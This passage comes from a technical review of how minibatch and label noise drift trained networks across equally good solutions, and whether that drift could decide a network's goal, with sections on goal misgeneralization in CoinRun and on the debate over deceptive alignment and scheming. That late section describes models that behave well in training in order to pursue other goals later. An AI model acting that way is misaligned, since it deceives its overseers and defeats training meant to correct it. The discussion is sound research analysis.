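- Gaussian noise in the parameters lowers the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, so it pushes small eigenvalues down fastest. A neuron that is inactive on every input contributes only zero rows to the Hessian, and the number of active neurons fell along with the number of nonzero eigenvalues.
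- Label noise reduced the sum of the eigenvalues. Fewer neurons became completely inactive, but each responded to fewer inputs.

Adam and a related optimizer, RMSprop, continued to make the network sparser without added noise. The paper suggests that the running average of squared gradients introduces noise near a solution. Another possible cause is that their steps, like those of normalized gradient descent, do not shrink as the gradient does.

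These simulations isolate the slow drift after a network fits its training data better than any of the experiments on larger networks. But they measure the activity of hidden neurons, not the network's output on unfamiliar inputs, and a network can become sparser without its output changing on any input.

Ratzon and colleagues then examined recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus that contains *place cells*, neurons that fire mainly at particular locations. In four data sets from mice and rats, the number or share of active place cells fell as the animals gained experience of an environment, while the remaining cells carried more information about position. These recordings lasted between 200 minutes and 11 days. In a fifth data set both measures stayed constant, but those mice had already spent six to nine days in the environment. The researchers suggest that the directed phase had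 ended by then, leaving only undirected wandering.

The animal data fit this account but don't test its mechanism, since no one can measure the Hessian of a mouse's loss function. Other explanations remain in play:

- *Stability through plasticity* (2025) models representational drift as random movement that leaves the output unchanged. This produces some of the changes that researchers usually attribute to learning, such as growing differences between the neural responses to separate memories.
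- *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compares recordings from the visual cortex of mice with convolutional networks under several kinds of noise. Dropout of whole neurons gave the closest match. In the mice, the most active neurons tended to become less active later.
- *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) lists further candidates, including the overwriting of old memories by new ones and random changes in synapses that other synapses then compensate for.

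A network's representations can also change without changing its output. In simulations in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024), the hidden layer of a fitted network kept changing under small noise, but the output weights continually adjusted and performance stayed stable. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden layer change without a learning signal, performance declined substantially.

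### Language models with the same pretraining loss

A language model's pretraining loss measures how well it predicts missing or upcoming words. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with almost the same pretraining loss can perform differently on *downstream tasks*, the tasks a developer later uses or adapts the model for.

They generated artificial text from three sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unobserved states and emits words), and the existing language model OPT. They knew the true probability of every word, so they could calculate the lowest achievable loss. They could also generate unlimited text, so the models did not have to repeat examples. The models ranged from 2 million to 730 million parameters. Most were transformers, and all learned to fill in a hidden word.

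In one comparison, researchers trained a 235-million-parameter transformer normally and another with an added objective meant to worsen its downstream performance without raising its pretraining loss. They also considered a hypothetical model that simply looks up the correct probabilities. In the downstream tasks, a linear classifier had to identify hidden grammatical categories in a sentence from the model's internal representations.

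| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible pretraining loss but the worst downstream accuracy. On a third task, the adversarial model was 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the normal one and had a higher sharpness (19.3 versus 8.0).

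Among transformers with almost the same pretraining loss on the grammar data, sharpness also fell as the models grew, from 19.8 to 12.6, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare sizes fairly, Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a large one with duplicated parts, which preserves its function and nearly all of its sharpness. The large network could therefore have ended at the small network's solution, but training led it to a flatter one.

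The comparison that most resembles the drift follows a single model over time. After the pretraining loss levelled off, sharpness kept falling and downstream accuracy kept rising, by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar data and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov model data.

### Why noise persists in text prediction

Liu and colleagues also adapted the theory of label noise to language models, where minibatch noise persists because no model can predict every word with certainty. They replace the zero-loss set with the set of parameters that reach the minimum achievable loss, where the model predicts the true probabilities.

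At such a solution the noise covariance equals the Hessian. To see why, suppose there are two possible words, the first appears with probability q, the model predicts q, and its output is the log-odds of that word. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is q − 1 when the first word appears and q when the second does. This derivative has mean zero and variance q(1 − q), which is also the second derivative of the loss. Natural variation in the text therefore acts like label noise with δ = 1.

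Liu and colleagues used this identity to prove that SGD on fresh data follows the same equation as SGD under label noise, with the speed divided by the batch size. They assume that training starts at a perfect solution, that the perfect solutions form a smooth manifold, and that the learning rate approaches zero.

Xu and colleagues suggest that language models might become sharper because some words are harder to predict than others. The identity implies that, with the cross-entropy loss, the curvature at a solution with correct predicted probabilities varies between words in exactly the same way as the noise. Unequal predictability alone therefore does not turn the drift towards sharper solutions. If the predicted probabilities are wrong, the curvature and noise matrices can differ, and unequal predictability might still have this effect.

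The experiments show that pretraining loss does not determine downstream performance, but they do not isolate the drift in this theorem or show how much the noise contributed. Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which reduces a different measure of sharpness from SGD and includes weight decay, which can also move a network among equally good solutions. They did not vary the noise after the loss levelled off. The loss was also only close to its minimum, so later checkpoints may have become slightly better at predicting words.

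A theorem in the same paper connects flatness with useful features in a very small language of left and right brackets. Every sentence contains equal numbers of each, and a one-layer transformer must fill in one missing bracket. It can count the two kinds or fit the answers with many random features. The counting solution is flatter because it needs only two neurons, which are never active on the same input, whereas the random features partly cancel one another. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution's features also suffice for counting brackets in arbitrary sequences, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for n downstream examples.

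In this language the other brackets determine the missing one, so the loss can reach zero. Minibatch noise would then vanish, and nothing would move ordinary SGD from the random-feature solution to the counting one. The theorem identifies a desirable solution but does not show that training reaches it.

### Evidence that noise matters little in a single pass

Other experiments suggest that SGD noise hardly affects the outcome when the model sees each example only once. According to Corlouer and colleagues, Vyas and colleagues (2024) studied the *golden path* hypothesis, which holds that noise-free gradient descent from the same starting point would reach a loss at least as low as SGD does. They switched convolutional networks and transformers from high to low noise partway through training, and the networks converged to the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. On this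 account, noise slows training but does not change which solution the network reaches.

Corlouer and colleagues also cite a proof of the hypothesis by Paquette and colleagues for convex quadratic losses in high dimensions. We can learn little about the drift from this proof, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so there are no flatter regions for the noise to push SGD toward.

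Vyas's and Liu's findings can both be correct. When a model is far from the lowest achievable loss, the gradient of the loss governs its path, and the slow effect of the noise may be too small to notice. Liu and colleagues studied models that had almost reached the lowest loss, where many solutions predict words equally well. Comparing pretraining losses can't distinguish those solutions, so it could miss a difference in how they perform on downstream tasks. Liu and colleagues note that training models this close to the lowest loss on real, large-scale text was computationally impractical at the time.

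### Three checks for a training run

The theory and experiments suggest three questions to ask of a particular training run.

**Are the data fitted?** The full gradient should be close to zero, because otherwise it can outweigh the drift. A training accuracy of 100% does not guarantee a small gradient, since a classifier can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

**Does noise remain?** The gradients on individual batches must still vary at the solution, and the kind of noise affects where the drift leads.

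**Are there enough steps?** The label-noise drift needs on the order of 1/η² steps, so the movement that took the two-feature model 67,400 steps at η = 0.01 would take about 67 billion at η = 0.00001. These figures are only a rough guide for large networks, whose constants can differ greatly from those in this model.

Pretraining a language model in a single pass usually fails the first check, because the model is still learning to predict the text when training ends and hasn't settled on a set of equally good solutions. There is still plenty of noise. The number of steps may be too small, but by less than favourable constants could make up. For example, a run of 500,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.0003 has about a twentieth of 1/η² steps. The lack of convergence is therefore a stronger reason for doubt than the number of steps. A model might still reach the minimum loss on simple or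 frequent patterns long before it does on the rest of the text, but the theorem and experiments of Liu and colleagues don't cover such partial convergence.

Repeated fine-tuning on a small data set is more likely to pass the first check. Whether it passes the second depends on the data. If each prompt has one target answer, the model can memorize the answers, and minibatch noise fades as it becomes confident. If the same prompt appears with several different answers, the model can at best predict their frequencies, and the noise persists. The noise covariance then equals the Hessian, as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, but here the data set is finite and the model can fit it.

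Training runs usually have too few steps for the drift to show, since it takes on the order of 1/η² steps. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for three passes over 10,000 examples, with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.00001. That is 600 steps, whereas 1/η² is ten billion. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so no parameter would move by much more than 0.006 in total. Small changes to many parameters can still alter a model's behaviour considerably, but here they would come mostly from fitting the new examples.

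Even the faster causes of movement would need far more time. At this learning rate, weight decay with γ = 0.1 takes about a million steps to act, and dropout of 10% of the neurons takes roughly 900,000. A hundred passes through the data would give only 20,000 steps. Fine-tuning with a much larger learning rate, or for far longer after the data are fitted, would allow more drift.

Reinforcement learning requires a different version of the first check because the model is trained on answers it generates. Each answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The counterpart of the zero-loss set is the set of parameters with the highest possible average reward on the training prompts.

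Noise can vanish on this set as well. A common method compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are correct and earn the same reward, every difference is zero, so the prompt causes no update, just as a fitted example causes none in minibatch SGD.

Random errors in the rewards would keep the updates going, but not necessarily toward lower sharpness. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and the model gives the first with probability q. The average reward is the same for every q, so no gradient holds q in place. The errors push the log-odds of the first answer up or down at random, by amounts that shrink as q approaches 0 or 1. The model would therefore wander and spend most of its time strongly preferring one answer, with chance determining which. This noise acts along the set of best solutions, whereas label noise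 in supervised learning acts only perpendicular to it.

A penalty for departing from the original model would oppose this wandering. It would also give different losses to solutions that earn the same reward, so the gradient could move the model toward some of them even without noise.

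## Could the drift decide which goal a network ends up with?

An agent can keep its skills in an unfamiliar environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure *goal misgeneralization*. The term does not apply if the agent merely gets stuck, because then its capabilities have failed to generalize. The *intended objective* is the reward used in training, and the *behavioural objective* is the reward the agent appears to maximize in the new environment.

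Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so collecting the coin and running to the end were both training-consistent goals, meaning that they produced the same behaviour in every training level. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, and this happened with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

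A goal in this sense is a description of behaviour, and more than one description can fit the same behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin, for example, so the researchers needed further tests to show that it was moving right. The part of the network that chooses actions had learned a direction, but the critic, a second part that predicts future reward during training, had learned to value a location.

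In another experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the reward equally well during training, so the reward alone cannot explain why the agent followed colour rather than shape.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already seen a large improvement from placing coins randomly in only 2% of training levels. Their maze agents were harder to correct, and kept relying on location until the reward's possible positions covered quite a large region.

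Simple success rates can hide the failure, because an agent running through a level often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of the displaced coins and a baseline agent 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The paper's method, which continues training on the changed levels without reward information, produced an agent that went back for coins.

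Varied training levels help rule out unintended goals, because running to the end no longer earns the full reward once some coins lie elsewhere. This does not explain why the original agent learned to run right when both goals fitted its training levels. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that give more frequent feedback. Another possibility is that the noise behind the drift selects the goal after the network has fitted its data.

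### An argument with four premises

For the drift to select the goal, four statements have to be true:

1. A path of zero or near-zero training loss joins networks with different training-consistent goals.
2. The networks differ in the quantity that the drift reduces.
3. Noise persists long enough to carry the parameters from one network to the other.
4. Earlier training has not already fixed the outcome.

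All four conditions hold in the two-feature model under SGD with label noise, if we let reliance on the first or the second feature represent a goal. The ellipse joins the two solutions, the sharpness falls steadily from one to the other, and the label errors never stop. The model ends up relying on the first feature from any starting point where both parameters are nonzero.

The fourth premise fails with Adam. Adam's measure of sharpness peaks partway along the ellipse, so a model should drift to whichever end is on its side of the peak. The fitting phase determines which side that is.

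### Paths between networks that rely on different cues

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They performed similarly on ordinary test pairs but differently on pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, a model that relies on shared words will label "the judge thanked the clerk" as following from "the clerk thanked the judge".

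The researchers took the five models that relied most on shared words and the five that relied on them least. They blended the weights of two models at a time in varying proportions and measured the loss along the resulting straight line through parameter space. The loss stayed low between models from the same group but rose to a barrier between models from different groups. They measured this loss on new sentences of the familiar kind, so the result does not directly show that the training loss has a barrier.

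In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created the difference deliberately. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on images with the box relied on it, while networks trained on plain images ignored it. Straight paths between the two again crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to make the networks match, but they easily found curved paths without one. Drawing on Nguyen's theorem and related work, they also argue that such a path always exists if the network is sufficiently overparameterized.

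The two-feature model shows why both findings can be true. The loss is zero everywhere on the ellipse, but the straight line from (√2, 0) to (0, 1) in parameter space cuts across the inside. At the line's midpoint, u1² = 0.5 and 2u2² = 0.5, so the model predicts 1 instead of 2 and the loss is 0.5. This barrier depends on the choice of parameters, because a straight line between the same two solutions in w1 and w2 fits the training example at every point.

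A barrier on a straight path therefore doesn't trap a network. It doesn't prove that two networks have different goals either, since reordering one network's neurons can create a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that once such symmetries are removed, a barrier does indicate that the networks rely on different cues, but they confirmed this mathematically only for a simplified one-hidden-layer model. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, straight low-loss paths typically require networks that share their early training or have matching neurons. The BERT models shared all their pretraining and still had barriers between them.

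Curved paths appear to be common. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) found them between independently trained networks in a range of newer architectures, including compact transformers. This is weaker evidence for the first premise than the box experiment, because networks that learn from the same data often rely on similar cues.

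The drift also requires the training loss to be more nearly equal across solutions than these experiments usually check. In the regularized loss of Damian and colleagues, moving the two-feature model from the sharp end of the ellipse to the flat end lowers the noise term λR by only about 0.005 (for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5). If the training loss were more than 0.005 higher at the flat end, the regularized loss would be lower at the sharp end. Lubana and colleagues mainly plot accuracy, which can stay level while the loss rises by much more than this.

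Finally, a researcher searching for a curved path between two solutions knows both ends. The drift only moves down the local slope of the sharpness, so it may not follow such a path even if one exists.

### Does sharpness carry information about goals?

Sharpness at a zero-loss solution depends only on the training outputs, so networks with different goals can be equally sharp. Suppose a network learns CoinRun by imitating a player, and some of its ReLU neurons respond only to a coin that is far from the wall. No training level contains such a coin, so these neurons stay inactive and their derivatives are zero. They add nothing to the sharpness, and label noise does not move their weights. A network that turns back for a misplaced coin can therefore be exactly as sharp as one that runs past it. Weight decay would slowly remove these neurons, whether they served the intended goal or another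 one.

If the goals require different computations on the training examples, their sharpness will usually differ, but the difference need not favour the intended goal. In the diagonal linear network, label noise disfavours features with large values, which may or may not be the intended ones, depending on the task. Even quite different computations can have the same sharpness, as in the networks of Wen and colleagues, where memorizing the data and learning the rule were equally flat.

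In the models of Xu and colleagues, SGD reduces the gradient fluctuation rather than the sharpness. So if two networks with different goals had the same sharpness but different gradient fluctuations, SGD might still favour the one with the smaller fluctuation.

Measurements on trained networks give little evidence of a link between sharpness and goals. In Juneja and colleagues' experiment, sharpness poorly predicted how much a BERT model relied on shared words. A model's group, defined by loss barriers on the straight paths between models, predicted this much better.

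*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* distinguishes two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness correlates closely with performance on new data. The weak one is that the flattest models perform well, even if some sharp ones do too. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or even negative, which counts against the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis matters more for the drift, because training with label noise for long enough leads to low-sharpness solutions that a set of ordinary training runs may not include.

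### Learning rates, flatness and spurious cues

A *spurious cue* predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a water background in photographs of water birds. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that large learning rates reduce reliance on such cues (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025). The effect appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer, on artificial and natural images. Most runs used a constant learning rate and no explicit weight penalty, and continued until the network classified every training example correctly.

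This result may not be evidence for the drift, even though larger steps strengthen the drift. Barsbey and colleagues' proposed explanation concerns the period before the network fits the data, and it requires training examples that contradict the cue. Such examples made up 2.5% of two of their data sets and 10% of several others.

Networks tend to learn the simple cue first and then misclassify the examples that contradict it. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which makes these wrong predictions more confident. Suppose a two-class network predicts the class that the cue indicates on every example, with log-odds of 1. The 2.5% of examples that contradict the cue then contribute about 10% of the cross-entropy loss. If the log-odds grow to 5, they contribute about 95%, because the loss on the correctly classified examples has almost vanished. The gradient then mainly pushes the network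 to fix the errors that the cue causes.

In the experiments, the largest share of the loss that came from examples contradicting the cue correlated very strongly with final accuracy on data without the spurious correlation. But this mechanism cannot determine which goal a network learns when several fit all the training data. If the cue fits every training example, as running right did in CoinRun, relying on it produces no training errors whose loss could grow as the network becomes more confident.

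Algorithms that seek flat solutions provide another kind of evidence. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared SGD with SAM, which computes each gradient after a short step uphill. They trained networks on data sets where an easy feature and a hard feature both helped to predict the label. To measure how well a network had learned each feature, they retrained only its final layer to recognize that feature, using data where the two features were unrelated.

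On photographs of celebrities, SAM lowered the error from 20.9% to 15.1% for the harder feature, gender, and from 10.9% to 8.7% for the easier one, hair colour. Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to SAM's individual steps rather than to flatness. SAM gives the training examples more equal influence, and it slows the learning of features that the network already represents well, which helps the network learn the others.

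Retraining the final layer shows what information a network contains, but not which of that information determines the network's own output. For example, an agent could represent the coin accurately and still run past it.

### How long does the noise have to last?

The three checks given earlier test the third premise, and ordinary fine-tuning usually fails because it has far too few steps.

Other forces can move a network after it has classified all its training examples correctly. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026), the remaining cross-entropy loss moves it. They repeated the original grokking experiment, in which a small transformer learns to add numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible sums. The parameters first enter a region where the training loss is low. The training loss can still fall there, and reducing it further can move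 the parameters to the part of the region where the loss on unseen sums is also low.

Whether a network learns the intended rule depends on which sums it is trained on. In a random split, the training half contains at least one of a + b and b + a for about 75% of the pairs of different numbers. Tian and colleagues instead kept both orders on the same side of the split, so training covered only about 50% of the pairs. With the same model, optimizer and amount of data, accuracy on unseen sums remained low in all ten repetitions. Continued drift through low-loss solutions therefore does not guarantee that a network learns the intended rule, even when the architecture can represent it.

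### What earlier training fixes

Juneja and colleagues tested whether models that relied on shortcuts just needed more training by tracking BERT models as they learned to recognize duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary between the two groups moved towards the group that generalized better, while models closer to the centre of either group moved further into it. But standard fine-tuning of BERT lasts only a few passes through the data, so the experiment can't rule out a much slower drift.

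Lubana and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning removes a network's reliance on a known cue. They first trained image classifiers on data in which most of the pictures contained the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. Because the new pictures contain no box, they are consistent with both following the box and ignoring it. The results below are for CIFAR-10 networks whose original training data had the box in 90% of the pictures.

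| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without the box | Accuracy with the box in a random position | Accuracy with the box intact but a random picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 64.7% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Medium learning rate | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the network could classify pictures without the box but still classified by the box whenever one appeared. The medium rate reduced this reliance on the box, and the last method, designed by Lubana and colleagues, eliminated it. Their method adds one penalty that creates a barrier on the straight path back to the original network, and another that makes the network's internal representations similar with and without the box. The method requires knowing the unwanted cue and having data that contain it.

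These results suggest that a network's existing goal tends to survive unless something acts against it specifically. They don't show that the old solution was the only one the network could have reached, because the fine-tuning did not include a long period of label noise.

### Which other processes could select the goal?

**Early feature learning** can favour a goal long before the network fits the data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network whose intended rule is exclusive-or. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input is informative alone. The data also contain a single feature that correlates with the label, and the paper proves that SGD prioritises this shortcut. This order of learning comes from the data, the architecture and the loss gradient, and would exist without any drift. It is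 also what Langosco and colleagues would expect, since they expect agents to learn the easier goal.

Initialization and data order matter more in some tasks than in others. They were the only differences between Juneja and colleagues' BERT models, so they must have caused the split into groups. But in CoinRun, the same wrong goal appeared with every reported seed, so something common to all the training runs must have favoured moving right.

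**The share of parameter space** that each function occupies is a third candidate. If we drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data, functions that occupy more of the space would come up more often. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these probabilities with how often SGD found each function, and the two correlated strongly across several architectures and data sets. They concluded that the share of parameter space is the main influence and that the optimizer and its settings matter less. They distinguished functions by their answers on test examples from the same source as the training data, so the result may not extend to goals that differ only in unfamiliar situations.

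This share and the drift often favor the same solutions but would lead to different results. In the two-feature model, the band of parameters with a loss below some small threshold is about 1.4 times as wide at the flat end of the ellipse as at the sharp end. Models drawn at random from the band would therefore include every mixture of the two features, with somewhat more of them near the flat end. Label noise would instead move almost every model all the way to the flat end.

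SGD and random draws can favour completely different solutions when the solutions are degenerate. If the loss rises as z² with distance z from a solution, it stays below 10⁻⁸ over a width of 0.0002. If it rises as z⁴, that width is 0.02, which is 100 times as large, so a random draw is much more likely to land near this solution. In the one-dimensional simulations of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, SGD with a large enough learning rate escaped from an ordinary minimum to a degenerate one. But when both minima were degenerate, one more than the other, no run moved to the more degenerate one.

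### Path dependence and counting arguments

AI alignment researchers have debated the closely related question of how much the details of a training run affect the goal a model learns. Training has high *path dependence* if runs with different initial weights or data orders produce very different models, and low path dependence if they all produce nearly the same model.

In the 2022 essay *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive models are likely whether path dependence is low or high. A deceptive model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. With low path dependence, the outcome depends on general biases of the training process, such as a bias toward simple models. With high path dependence, it depends on the order in which the model acquires its abilities and goals.

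Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* likewise separates arguments about the path of training from arguments about the properties of the final model. The second kind includes a *counting argument*: a great many long-term goals would lead a model to behave well during training for strategic reasons, so a model that behaves well may be likely to have one of them. Carlsmith gave some weight to a cautious version of this argument.

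Belrose and Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In Wen and colleagues' task, for example, nearly all the functions that fit the training examples are right on only about half of the remaining inputs, yet some of the trained networks learned the correct rule. Treating these functions as equally likely therefore gives the wrong prediction.

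Hubinger replied that the argument should count the parameter settings or programs that implement each kind of model, which gives simple functions more weight. This is closer to the work of Mingard and colleagues, but it still assumes that training finds each kind of model roughly in proportion to how many solutions implement it.

A completed drift would violate that assumption. On the ellipse, solutions that mix the two features vastly outnumber the single flattest solution, but label noise still moves the network to the flattest one. This does not support either side of the debate about deception, because no one has shown that deceptive models are generally flatter or sharper than honest ones. If the deceptive behaviour depends on neurons that stay inactive throughout training, sharpness could not distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one.

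The drift does weaken one argument that goals are permanent. Carlsmith discusses the idea that a model's goal "crystallizes" once the model performs as well as possible in training, because no change to the goal could then improve its performance. But label noise can change a network even when its performance can't improve. Whether it would change the goal depends on the same four premises.

The drift can also make training less dependent on its path. Li and colleagues proved that label noise recovers a sparse linear function from almost every starting point, so in that setting the drift erases the influence of the initial weights. Xu and colleagues found a similar result for deep linear networks, in which every solution that minimizes the gradient fluctuation has the same Hessian eigenvalues. That result is less relevant to goals, because all deep linear networks that fit their data compute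 the same function if the training inputs span the input space. The outcome still depends on the earlier path if the drift has too little time or if a ridge blocks it, as in the two-feature model under Adam.

### What each theory contributes to a prediction

The landscape theorems mainly concern the first premise. For a sufficiently wide network, they rule out the claim that a goal is permanent because its solutions form an isolated valley. But a network could move through the connected set of solutions from the wrong goal to the intended one, or the reverse.

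We can use the drift theory to predict the direction and speed of the drift, but only if we know the starting solution, the optimizer and the noise covariance. To predict a goal, we also need to know how the solutions in each part of the zero-loss set behave on new inputs. In the two-feature model, we can read this off the coefficients. For a large network, we could forecast that the sharpness will fall by half and still not know whether the agent will turn back for the coin.

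### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have started with a network known to follow the wrong one of two goals that both fit the training data, added fresh label noise, and measured whether the goal changed. Damian and colleagues added such noise to poorly performing image classifiers and greatly improved their test accuracy, but they did not measure which cues the networks relied on before and after.

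Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report the closest behavioural match in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*. They first trained networks on data with fixed errors in a random 10% of the labels, and then on the correct labels, so the errors came before the clean training instead of after it. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the test examples. A larger drop in accuracy meant greater reliance.

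In an artificial data set, a simple feature and several complex ones each determined the class. After standard training, shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50.3%, or chance level, while shuffling either of two complex ones had no effect. Networks whose training began with wrong labels scored 64.2% with the simple feature shuffled, and 91.6% and 97.1% with the complex ones shuffled. All the networks classified the unshuffled data perfectly, so starting with wrong labels had changed which features they used without changing their test accuracy.

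Pretraining with wrong labels did not always move networks towards the harder feature. In another data set, each image combined a handwritten digit with a harder-to-recognize item of clothing. When the digit matched the class only 95% of the time, networks given standard training relied mainly on the clothing, and their accuracy was still 93.1% when the digits were shuffled. With pretraining on wrong labels, accuracy on the shuffled images fell to 81.2%, so these networks relied more on the digit, which was easier to recognize but less reliable. In bird photographs whose background always matched the class during training, the pretraining raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 38.5% to 44.1% but lowered it on matching ones from 85.2% to 78.1%.

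Vashisht and colleagues suggest that a network needs a complicated decision boundary to fit the wrong labels, and that later training on correct labels can't return it to a simpler one. If they are right, earlier training determined the outcome of the experiment. The result also fits the theory of minibatch noise, because the noise fades as the network fits the corrected labels, leaving little to move the network afterwards.
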